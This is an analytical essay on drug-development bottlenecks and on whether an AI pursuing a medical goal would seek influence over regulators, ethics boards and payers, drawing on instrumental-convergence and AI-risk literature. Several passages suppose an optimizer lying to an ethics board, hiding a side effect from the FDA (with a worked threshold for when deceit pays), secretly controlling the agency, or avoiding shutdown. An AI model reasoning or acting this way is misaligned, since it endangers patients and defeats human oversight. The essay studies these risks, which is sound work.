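# Institutional bottlenecks in medicine and the instrumental value of influence

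## What stands between a discovered cure and a treated patient?

Drug development turns a substance that acts on a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It runs from laboratory research through tests in animals and people to a regulator's approval, and then to factories, insurers and clinics. A bottleneck is the step whose capacity or duration limits the output of the whole process. Some bottlenecks in medicine are biological, such as the time a tumour takes to shrink, while others are institutional, set by rules, budgets or human decisions.

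Artificial intelligence has made it a practical question what holds medicine back most. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. Dattani and Trefethen open an episode of their podcast *Hard Drugs* with that remark and describe two camps. People in the first, common in San Francisco, think that science mainly lacks brilliant minds, and that hundreds of millions of AI researchers could work out human biology with few experiments. People in the second, many of whom have developed drugs themselves, think the main obstacles are toxicity, the cost of trials, manufacturing and health systems. If the second camp is right, more thinking would do little to help an AI system with a medical goal, partly because it would still need other people's consent. Influence over those people would then have instrumental value, as a means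 to the medical goal.

### From laboratory to prescription

A drug usually begins with a target, often a protein whose activity drives the disease, and a compound that acts on it. Grant committees, which want good science, decide which targets academic scientists can afford to study. Research directors at companies decide which compounds to pursue, and they want a product that will repay its cost. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, traced the research behind drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2014, and found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a target and the first clinical trial.

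The sponsor, the company or body that runs a drug's trials and applies for its approval, next tests the drug in cells and animals to look for poisonous effects and a safe first dose. Before giving the drug to any human in the United States, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application. FDA staff, who check that the first volunteers will not face an unreasonable risk, have 30 days to object. An ethics board also reviews the trial plan to judge whether the possible benefit justifies the risk and whether volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. Meanwhile, hospital lawyers negotiate with the sponsor over payment and liability.

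In phase I, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy, to find a tolerable dose. In phase II, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for a sign that it works. In phase III, they compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Between phases, the sponsor's managers decide whether to continue, and they want a drug that will both work and sell. Throughout this process, sponsors must coordinate with the FDA on trial design, the analysis of results and permission to escalate human testing, as Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* explains.

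If phase III goes well, the sponsor applies for approval. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wrote in the 1990s that the law requires the FDA to find the drug safe and effective for the use on its label, and to find that the manufacturer can ensure its quality. Reviewers therefore examine the trial data while inspectors check the factory for proof that every batch will match the last. The agency's managers also want to meet the review deadlines they agreed with industry in return for fees. According to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 39 of them at the first attempt, and sent 19 letters of refusal.

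Approval allows a company to sell the drug, but a payer, such as an insurer or a national health service, still has to decide whether to buy it. The payer wants to get as much health as it can from a limited budget, so it may refuse, or cover the drug only for patients whom cheaper drugs haven't helped. Then a doctor has to prescribe it and the patient has to collect it. In the United States, more than half of new prescriptions for novel medicines go unfilled, largely because of high costs and the terms of patients' insurance, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications*.

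### The time budget

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) reports that clinical development takes 8.3 years, FDA review takes 9.9 months, and a drug entering phase I has a 7.9 percent chance of approval. OpenAI concludes that the bottleneck lies in the clinical pipeline. The paper advocates for AI in the life sciences and comes from a company that sells AI, so its numbers need to be traced to their sources, though they mostly hold up.

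The 8.3-year figure comes from *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022), which used FDA documents on 405 drugs that the agency approved between 2010 and 2020. It is the median time from the first human trial to marketing authorisation, so it already includes the FDA's review, and a reader of OpenAI's paper who adds the 9.9 months to it counts that review twice. The median covers only approved drugs, whose individual times ranged from under 5 years to over 20.

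More recent figures depend on what is measured. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, Smith, Hart and colleagues at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, found a median of about 8 years for drugs that won their first approval between 2020 and 2024. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the industry median at 10 years in 2025. These figures do not show a two-year slowdown, because Smith and colleagues timed each approved drug from its first phase I trial, which they distinguish from broader programme measures that may also count planning and start-up. The trend within the broader measure is more informative. It fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025, equalling the 2022 peak, according to an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

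The FDA took a median of 9.9 months to review the drugs it approved between a 2012 reform and the end of 2022, down from 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees. *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time* covers approvals through 2024 and reports a median of 10.0 months. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives median times to approval of 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 for standard ones. These medians match the agency's deadlines for new molecules (goals of six and ten months, plus a 60-day filing check), so reviewers seem to use the time they have.

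*Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* covers 340 approvals from 2015 to 2022. Drugs outside any expedited programme took a median of 7.2 years to reach submission and 8.3 years including review, so review made up about 13 percent of the total.

The FDA is now trying to shorten its reviews further. Under a new voucher programme, it aims to finish reviews in one to two months for companies whose products match national health priorities, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the agency approved a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy 54 days after submission. For a typical new drug, a review that quick would take about eight months off a path of eight to ten years. A refusal adds more time than a slow review does. Brown and colleagues estimated that failing to win approval in the first round adds 829 days to the review.

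The 7.9 percent comes from the biotechnology industry's trade association. BIO (2021) gave it for the years 2011 to 2020. Newer data look worse: Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the chance at 6.7 percent for 2014 to 2023. That number is a product of four success rates, for phase I, phase II, phase III and the application:

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067

Out of 1,000 drugs that enter phase I, about 470 pass it, 132 pass phase II and 72 pass phase III. Only about six of those 72 fail at the application stage. The regulator's formal refusals account for very little of the loss, but this understates the regulator's influence, since a sponsor that expects a refusal may never apply.

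### Where biology stops and institutions start

A rough way to tell the two kinds of limit apart is to imagine that everyone involved agreed tomorrow to decide differently. Any delay that remained would come from biology or physics.

By that test, the clearest institutional delays fall between trials, after a sponsor finishes one study and before it begins the next. These gaps grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials attributes such delays to late decisions about which drugs to back, badly matched resources and teams that were not ready, though IQVIA has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells help with these problems. Phase II failure is near the other extreme, because many drugs fail there by doing too little for patients, which no committee's decision can change. But Norstella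 points out that companies also drop drugs that could not earn a return in a crowded market, so the separation is not clean even here.

Most steps involve both natural and institutional limits. Recruitment, which on IQVIA's figures lengthened from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, depends on how many people have the disease, but also on how many of them can join a trial given the entry criteria, the number of hospitals that have signed contracts, and how overworked the staff are. Both kinds of limit affect rare diseases. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with orphan status, the US designation for rare-disease treatments, spent about 1.5 years longer in development, although their trials are smaller. They suggest that patients are hard to find, that doctors know little about the natural course of these diseases, and that sponsors may have to develop new ways of measuring benefit.

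The length of a trial also depends on both biology and regulatory requirements. Sotorasib, Amgen's lung cancer drug, went from its first human trial in 2018 to US approval in May 2021. This took about 2.8 years, including about 0.4 years of review. Smith and colleagues present it as an exceptional case. Amgen had picked patients whose tumours carried one particular mutation, and the tumours responded in about 36 percent of them. The trial could be short because the tumours responded quickly and the FDA accepted tumour response as grounds for approval. Tumour response is a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. If the FDA had required proof of longer survival first, Amgen would have needed a longer trial of the same drug in the same disease.

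Brown and colleagues measured this difference. Accelerated approval, the FDA's route for drugs with such surrogate evidence, was associated with clinical development that was 3.0 years shorter. Priority review, which only speeds up the FDA's reading of the application, cut the review by 103 days and had no detectable effect on total development time. Accelerated approval probably doesn't account for all three years, since drugs that show an early effect are the most likely to qualify.

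That objection has less force for cystic fibrosis, where Vertex developed four drugs for the same disease. The fourth, elexacaftor, reached approval in 1,043 days without accelerated approval, while the earlier three had each spent more than 2,000 days in clinical development. Brown and colleagues credit experience and reduced regulatory uncertainty, though the drugs also differed, and a drug with a larger effect can be shown to work in a smaller trial.

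### What a medical optimizer would ask for

A medical optimizer is an AI system that plans and acts to achieve a medical goal, such as curing a disease, as fully or as fast as it can. Suppose one has found a promising compound. More computing power would let it compare more variants and predict more side effects before anyone took the drug, and more laboratories would let it run the experiments that computation can't replace. But neither would get a hospital to sign a contract or an insurer to cover the drug.

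To get a discovered cure to patients, an optimizer would need influence, which is the ability to change what people or institutions decide, by argument, evidence, money, office, pressure or deceit. The term is neutral here. An optimizer that persuades an ethics board to accept a simpler consent form uses argument, and one that sends the FDA a better analysis of the trial data uses evidence. It could use money openly by buying a priority review voucher, which US law lets some sponsors sell. Brown and colleagues report prices of $100 million or more, close to $1 million for each day the voucher moves the review deadline forward. Office means having a formal role in the decision, as an AI system would if an agency let it rank applications. Pressure means making a refusal damaging to the official who has to sign it, for instance through a press campaign. An optimizer that hid a side effect from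 reviewers would be using deceit.

The figures do not make any one of these inputs the obvious choice. If better predictions doubled the phase II success rate from 28 to 56 percent, and the other rates held, twice as many of the drugs that enter trials would reach patients, without the optimizer having to persuade anyone. Some early evidence on AI's progress towards this comes from Roland (2026), *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, which reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed phase I 75 percent of the time, well ahead of comparable programmes without AI. In phase II they did no better than their peers, and development as a whole did not get faster. The sample is small, and most of these programmes used AI to design molecules against known targets.

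Influence seems to be of little use if it only makes reviews quicker, but much more useful if it shapes decisions about what evidence to demand, which trial to fund next and which drugs to pay for. Whether a medical optimizer would want more computing power, more laboratories or more influence depends first on the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more progress a little more intelligence produces while the other inputs stay fixed.

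## Why might an AI with a medical goal want influence at all?

A medical optimizer would want computing power, laboratories or influence only as means to a cure. Wanting, in this sense, doesn't require feelings. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which aimed for checkmate in the sense that it chose moves by working out where they led. An optimizer would want influence in the same way if including it in its plans led to more cures or faster ones.

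### From a cure to a reason for influence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* and summarised it in a March 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). In the talk, he imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. An unplugged robot can't play chess, and more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. He also expected such a system to treat barriers as problems to solve.

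In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a thesis about agents in general, which he called instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Omohundro had spoken of "drives", a word Bostrom thought misleading. Most people fill out tax returns without having a drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. A medical optimizer might likewise seek influence because it helps achieve a medical goal, without having a drive for influence itself.

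For medicine the argument runs as follows:

1. The optimizer has a final goal, such as curing everyone who has a certain disease.
2. It compares plans by how fully and how soon each would achieve that goal.
3. Every plan that ends with treated patients depends on decisions by other people, such as ethics boards, regulators and payers.
4. The ability to change those decisions would make most of these plans more likely to succeed.
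5. The optimizer therefore has a reason to acquire that ability, even before it knows which plan it will follow.

Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals are unknown. A medical optimizer's goal is known, but the optimizer can't yet tell which plan will work. Most drugs that enter phase I are never approved. A laboratory equipped for one type of molecule loses much of its value if that type fails, while a good reputation with the regulator helps whichever compound survives.

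So far this gives the optimizer only *a* reason, which other reasons may outweigh. It also applies equally to honest argument and to deceit.

### Russell's cancer case

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a medical AI going wrong. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. There are too few trial patients, so within weeks it forcibly gives every living person several kinds of tumour, as this is the fastest way to run the trials. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes and disputes this passage.

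One way to find the fault is to change the request one part at a time. Without the words "as quickly as possible", the system would have no reason to prefer weeks to decades. But it might still follow the same plan, because if it tried to make a cure as likely as it could, eight billion test subjects would be more useful than a few thousand.

The wording is also at fault. By Russell's figure, cancer kills about nine million people a year. The whole point of the request is to prevent those deaths, but it mentions only a cure. A system that counted deaths would not give tumours to everyone alive, so better wording would help by adding something the request left out. The underlying problem seems to be that the system gives no weight to anything its instructions don't mention, including the health and consent of the people it experiments on.

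Russell's own diagnosis is similar. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that the standard model of AI, in which designers build systems to optimise a fixed, known objective, becomes untenable in the real world because people can't specify objectives completely and correctly. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He told the Future of Life Institute that a request is "evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth". A machine built on that principle would have reason to check with people before inducing tumours in anyone.

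Some invented numbers show how little concern for people would be enough to stop Russell's plan. Suppose the plan brings the cure forward by 20 years and harms 8 billion people, and suppose the system scores each plan by

*T* + *λH*

where *T* is the number of years until the cure, *H* is the number of people it wrongs, and *λ* is the delay it would accept to avoid wronging one person. A lower score is better. The tumour plan wins only if *λ* is below 20 ÷ 8 billion years, which is less than a tenth of a second.

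Influence is much harder to rule out this way. Suppose that misleading the ten members of an ethics board would save three months. To reject that plan, the system would have to accept about nine days of delay for each person it avoided deceiving. At Russell's rate, some 225,000 people would die of cancer in those nine days. A humane system could therefore refuse to give anyone a tumour and still lie to the board, unless it also valued honesty for its own sake or expected the lie to do damage later. A rule against experiments without consent would not remove the shortage of trial patients. The fastest remaining plan would be to get people's consent, by explaining the trial well or by playing down its risks.

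### When the reason would be strong enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, asks what conditions an AI must meet before it "goes rogue", his term for seeking power in ways its designers did not intend. His conditions concern the AI's agency, motivation and overall incentives.

To meet the agency condition, a system has to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and some of the plans it considers must involve gaining power. A model that ranks molecules doesn't do this, but an agent that runs a whole drug programme might, because it has to predict how a regulator will respond to a trial design, and it can use the same knowledge to work out what would change the regulator's mind.

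The motivation condition requires the system to care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code may have no time to hack into useful extra computers. Likewise, an agent that has to design a molecule by Friday would gain little from influence at the FDA. But an agent that must bring a drug to patients has to plan for the eight to ten years that trials and review now take, which is ample time to cultivate officials and benefit from it. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short. One way for a company to give its systems bounded goals is to divide drug development into short tasks for separate systems.

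Even an AI that plans for the long term may have better options than going rogue. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has even odds of getting away with it, but if she does, she will spend her life on the run. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

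A medical optimizer would face a similar choice if it could hide a side effect from the FDA. Let the drug be worth 1 if it reaches patients, and let the optimizer's other drugs be worth another 1 in total. If it reports the side effect, the FDA approves the drug with probability *h*, and the other drugs are safe. If it hides the side effect, it gets everything with probability *q*, and otherwise someone finds out and it loses everything. Hiding pays only if

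2*q* > *h* + 1

If an application had the average 92 percent chance of approval, the optimizer would need to be more than 96 percent sure of getting away with the deception. If disclosing the side effect cut the chance of approval to 30 percent, that threshold would fall to 65 percent. Any reluctance to deceive would raise both thresholds. An optimizer that cared about patients would also weigh the harm from the side effect, so it would be most tempted to deceive when it was convinced that the drug did more good than harm and that the reviewers had misjudged the drug.

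Open argument counts as an honest method in this comparison. If the optimizer can persuade reviewers with a good analysis, *h* goes up and the optimizer has less to gain from deceit.

Carlsmith finds the case for the incentive condition much less clear than the case for the other two. He writes that the classic argument assumes an AI that could take over the world very easily and by many routes, so it needn't worry about failure and can find a route that avoids its scruples. An optimizer that has to get a drug past the FDA, hundreds of hospitals and dozens of insurers is in a weaker position.

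Karnofsky gives the best reason to worry anyway. He expects people to push AI systems towards ever more ambitious and open-ended tasks, and he thinks ethical restraint will be hard to train, because trainers can punish only the power grabs they notice. If a company rewarded an optimizer for approvals, it might punish the falsified trial reports it caught and unknowingly reward the ones it missed. Karnofsky admits in Cold Takes that he finds the step from having unintended aims to seeking control less convincing than the rest of his case.

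### Why a general appetite for power can't choose between computers and influence

Omohundro and Bostrom said little about power as such. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines it precisely: an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He then imagines an agent that always maximises its expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the results. Nothing is known about this agent's goals, so it is as likely to favour one outcome as another.

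If one position offers such an agent everything that another offers and something more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. More money, energy or computing power might have this effect, though Tarsney notes that this requires some idealisation. The agent would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get such a position. Power is a convergent goal in this sense.

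But Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. His proof compares two positions, and which one is better depends on what the agent wants. With four possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth is certain to get one it likes in the first position, but has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second.

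An AI with the goal of preventing a catastrophic pandemic would have one outcome to avoid. Far fewer futures would satisfy the goal of curing pancreatic cancer, because most possible futures leave the disease uncured. An AI with that goal would therefore want whatever most increased the chance of a cure.

Computing power and influence seem to form a pair of this kind. A medical optimizer would accept either if it had to give up nothing in return, but each allows things the other doesn't. Influence over the FDA would be nearly worthless for a disease with no promising compound, while more computing power might add very little for a disease with a cure that insurers refuse to cover. So the optimizer's preference depends on each disease and its bottlenecks, and the theory of power alone can't settle it.

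In *Instrumental Divergence*, an even more sceptical paper in decision theory, Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires and finds narrower tendencies, including a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. An optimizer with that bias might seek a written agreement with the FDA on trial design before spending years on a trial, as human sponsors do, and have no further interest in power.

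Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict rather little in a world like today's, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. Medicine fits the second case well because authority over it is split among many bodies.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

Bostrom's definition combines the claim that power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad, also a philosopher, separates the two. The argument that AI threatens humanity requires the stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower everyone else. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also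 cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Some researchers have tried to bridge this gap with theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world, the best policy tends to be keeping options open. Shutdown closes nearly all of them. Thorstad replies that we can infer little from this about any agent people have actually trained. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap the two numbers on paper, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. By the same reasoning, counting the power-seeking optimizers we can imagine is a poor way to predict whether a company would build one.

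Thorstad replies to Russell that the cancer case assumes a machine with a primitive grasp of instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and that infecting people would cause needless harm. He concludes that the model understood that it should not pursue the cure at all costs.

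This is a good reply to the story as Russell tells it. A system built on a language model is unlikely to miss that people don't want tumours. But understanding a constraint is different from acting on it. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that belief and motive are separate, and much human behaviour supports it. Most embezzlers, for example, know that embezzlement is wrong. Karnofsky's worry about training adds to the problem, because a system that understands what its judges approve of is also better able to fool them. A refusal in a chat doesn't show whether a model will keep to a constraint or can merely describe it. Researchers now run more informative tests, in which they give an agent a real task, have someone block it and watch what the agent does.

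The question was also easy, because nobody defends infecting the whole of humanity. An optimizer pursuing influence would more often face choices such as whether to put a weak result in the summary for an ethics board or in an appendix. Decent people sometimes rationalize the wrong choice in such cases.

Still, Thorstad is mainly arguing about catastrophe, and his objection holds there. The usefulness of power to a medical goal doesn't show that an optimizer would try to disempower humanity. But his argument is compatible with an optimizer that pursues influence the way he pursues his salary, or somewhat more aggressively.

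### Being heard, swaying a decision, controlling an institution

How much influence is worth having depends on what a little more would add. An optimizer is *heard* if an institution considers its evidence but remains free to ignore it. Drug sponsors already have this much influence when they discuss trial design with FDA staff. An optimizer can *sway* a decision if the institution sometimes decides differently because of it, as when a trusted analyst settles a close case. It *controls* the institution if it gets the decision it wants whatever the evidence shows.

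An agent can have control without holding a formal office. Tarsney imagines a group of friends so deferential that, when they order pizza, any one of them could choose the toppings just by speaking up. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. If FDA reviewers accepted every recommendation an AI system made, the system would control approvals even though humans still signed them.

If a drug clearly works, an optimizer should be able to get most of what it needs by being heard. The ability to sway reviewers matters more when they have to use judgment, for example over whether to accept tumour shrinkage as a surrogate endpoint, a choice that can take years off development. Control would also let the optimizer win approval for drugs that the evidence doesn't support. That power would be of little use to an optimizer that aimed at cures, since drugs that don't work cure nobody, but it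 would be very useful to one that its designers had rewarded for the number of approvals.

Control of the FDA could also help an optimizer with the right goal skip trials whose results it felt sure of, or stop officials from reversing a decision or shutting it down. But doctors and insurers rely on the FDA's approval partly because they believe the agency judges for itself. If they learned that an AI system controlled the agency, its approval would persuade fewer of them to prescribe or cover a drug. The optimizer would have to keep its control secret, and it would risk losing even the chance to be heard if anyone found out.

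## When is influence worth more than computing power or laboratories?

The phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he illustrates the idea with an air force that gains little by hiring more pilots because it has run out of planes.

Amodei imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even they would be limited by the fixed speed at which cells and animals grow, data that nobody has collected, processes too chaotic to predict, and the laws of physics. Human laws, habits and the behaviour of governments would also limit them. Amodei writes that an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals fit what people want, would not want to break laws or harm anyone to get past these human limits.

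Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that they often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If he is right about such cases, a medical optimizer at the start of a project should want computing power.

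Amodei expects that intelligence will later find ways around human limits too, "within ethical limits". AI might help improve the clinical trial system, create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the science so that trials become cheaper or less necessary. The first two take influence because a legislature or regulator has to agree. Better science can also depend on regulators. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) urges drug agencies to write standards now for accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests, because they might otherwise keep requiring the old tests after the new methods work. So even a law-abiding AI of the kind Amodei hopes for would have some use for influence.

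An optimizer might need less influence than he suggests, because some countries already let trials start faster. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), reports that sites there begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States, though her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. An optimizer could run its first trial in Australia without persuading anyone to change the rules.

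### A ceiling on what intelligence can add

Amodei's list doesn't show how much the limits matter. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, supplies a model that does. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large set of tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest, where "machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. If *r* is the rate at which a research team gets through each task, the team's overall progress is proportional to

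(average of *r*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*)

The number *θ* sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At *θ* = 1, a project's overall speed is the ordinary average of its speeds on each task, so great speed at one task makes up for slowness at another. At *θ* = −1, it is the harmonic average, which stays close to the lowest speeds. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones imagined a cancer project that works at speed 1 on every task and then becomes infinitely fast at half of them. The harmonic average of one and infinity is two, so the project only doubles its speed, because the other half of the tasks still take as long as before.

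Now let *s* be the share of research spending that goes to machines. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of

(1 − *s*)^(−1/*b*), where *b* = *θ*/(*θ* − 1)

With *θ* = −1, *b* is 1/2 and the exponent is −2. Jones sets *s* at about 1/3 because labour accounts for around two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics. The ceiling is then (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

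That number is the product of two 1.5-fold speedups. When the machine tasks take no time, a third of the total time disappears, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. The machine tasks also stop costing anything, so the team can spend the third of its budget that went to them on people, which makes the human tasks 1.5 times as fast. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the rest depend on things like centrifuges and buildings, each factor shrinks to 1.2 and the ceiling falls to 1.44.

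Most of the gain comes well before machines become infinitely productive. In Jones's formula, machines that are 100 times as productive speed up progress by a factor of 2.04, and any further improvement, however large, adds at most about another 10 percent.

The ceiling on progress rises much more when AI takes over tasks that people do now. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress could be 4 times as fast, and if they took over nine-tenths, it could be 225 times as fast. People still do some of these tasks because AI can't yet do them. Others, such as voting on an ethics board or signing an approval, require a person by law or custom, so making AI more capable wouldn't let it take them over.

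Jones's model has no term for influence, but a simple extension would let influence change the share of human tasks that institutions allow AI to do. If that share rose from a quarter to a half, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 9. Extra intelligence would add nothing here, because intelligence is already infinite in the formula. Influence could also get people to decide faster while leaving them in charge.

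### How strong are the bottlenecks?

These ceilings depend heavily on *θ*. At *θ* = −1/2, the ceiling of 2.25 rises to about 3.4, and as *θ* approaches zero, the ceiling disappears. The main model in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) corresponds to *θ* = 0, where enough computing power can make up for any shortage of scientists, though the paper also examines the case where computers are poorer substitutes.

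Jones's evidence for a value near −1 comes from work on teams. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) scored scientists and inventors by the citations to their work and tested which kind of average of members' scores best predicted a team's impact. The best predictor was typically close to the harmonic average, which gives more weight to a team's weaker members than to its stars. Jones reports that *θ* was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied and about −1 in the median field.

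A weak co-author is not much like a slow regulator, and Jones acknowledges that the study varied the people on a team, not the machines. But the history of computing supports the same conclusion. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet Jones sees no comparable jump in how fast economists learn about the economy. The argument is more direct for a single drug, because discovery, trials and approval mostly happen one after another, and the harmonic average describes the speed of such a process.

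*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is much more optimistic. In its conservative scenario, total research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. It allows for easy discoveries coming first and for researchers working in parallel getting in each other's way, but these effects make extra effort less productive without putting a ceiling on progress. One of its examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which it estimates produced in one year what would have taken experimenters 80 years at the current rate.

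Jones also discusses AlphaFold but draws the opposite lesson. Researchers who know a protein's shape still have to find a compound that acts on it and test that compound in cells, animals and people. The two accounts are compatible, since one is about finding protein structures and the other is about making drugs. They would conflict over whether AI could replace the trial itself, as AlphaFold replaced a lot of slow laboratory work. I expect replacing trials to take far longer, because the data needed to predict what a drug does in people come mostly from giving drugs to people.

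Such ceilings can arise even without patients or slow-growing cells. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives one of the same form for AI research, even with unlimited computing power. It requires only that some work can be done only by humans and can't easily be replaced by other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise warns that computing power loses value in research if it grows much faster than human labour.

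### The price of each delay

Jones's model weights tasks by cost, which makes it a poor guide to delays. A sponsor may spend little on a drug while waiting for a regulator's answer, but a month of that wait delays patients as much as a month of an expensive trial.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) considers a 36-month research project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory, of which 3 months are biological waiting that nobody can shorten. If AI does the mental work 100 times as fast and the other 9 months of laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project takes 3.6 months. The waiting still takes 3 of those months, so its share of the total rises from 8 percent to 83 percent.

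Their calculation treats ethics approval as mental work, so it too becomes 100 times as fast. Four of the seven senior researchers who judged this speed-up found it plausible. An AI could fill in the forms that fast, but the board would still have to meet, and the same paper reports average approval times of between 50 and 138 days. At that pace, approval would add between 1.6 and 4.5 months, and at the upper end it would more than double the length of the project.

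The shadow price of a limit is how much the goal would gain from loosening that limit by one unit. Suppose a hypothetical drug takes 16 years to reach patients: 5 for discovery, 8 for trials, 1 for review, and 2 to set up a factory and get insurers to cover it. The numbers are illustrative, and the steps don't overlap. If AI cuts discovery to half a year, the total falls to 11.5 years.

| Change | Saving out of the original 16 years | Saving out of the remaining 11.5 years |
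|---|---|---|
| End all discovery time | 5 years (31%) | 0.5 years (4%) |
| Shorten trials by a quarter | 2 years (13%) | 2 years (17%) |
| Abolish review | 1 year (6%) | 1 year (9%) |
| Halve the time for factory and coverage | 1 year (6%) | 1 year (9%) |

At first, eliminating discovery time would save more time than all the other changes combined. Once AI has eliminated most of it, shortening trials by a quarter saves four times as much time as eliminating the rest, because little discovery time remains and trials take as long as before.

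Measured per year saved, every step in this example has the same shadow price, because removing a year from any of them brings the drug to patients a year sooner. The steps differ in how many years are left to remove and how much removing them costs. Suppose $10 million of computing would shorten the remaining discovery time by a tenth, or 18 days, while the same sum spent on more trial hospitals would shorten the trials by 2 percent, or 58 days. The optimizer should pay for the hospitals. If the sponsor could build the factory during the trials, faster construction would save no time until the trials became short enough for the factory to delay the drug.

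The example also shows why a high shadow price on trial time isn't automatically a reason to seek influence. An optimizer could shorten trials by designing a drug with a larger effect, which doctors can detect in fewer patients, or by paying for more trial sites. It could also persuade a regulator to accept earlier evidence, which is the only one of these options that requires an institution to change its position.

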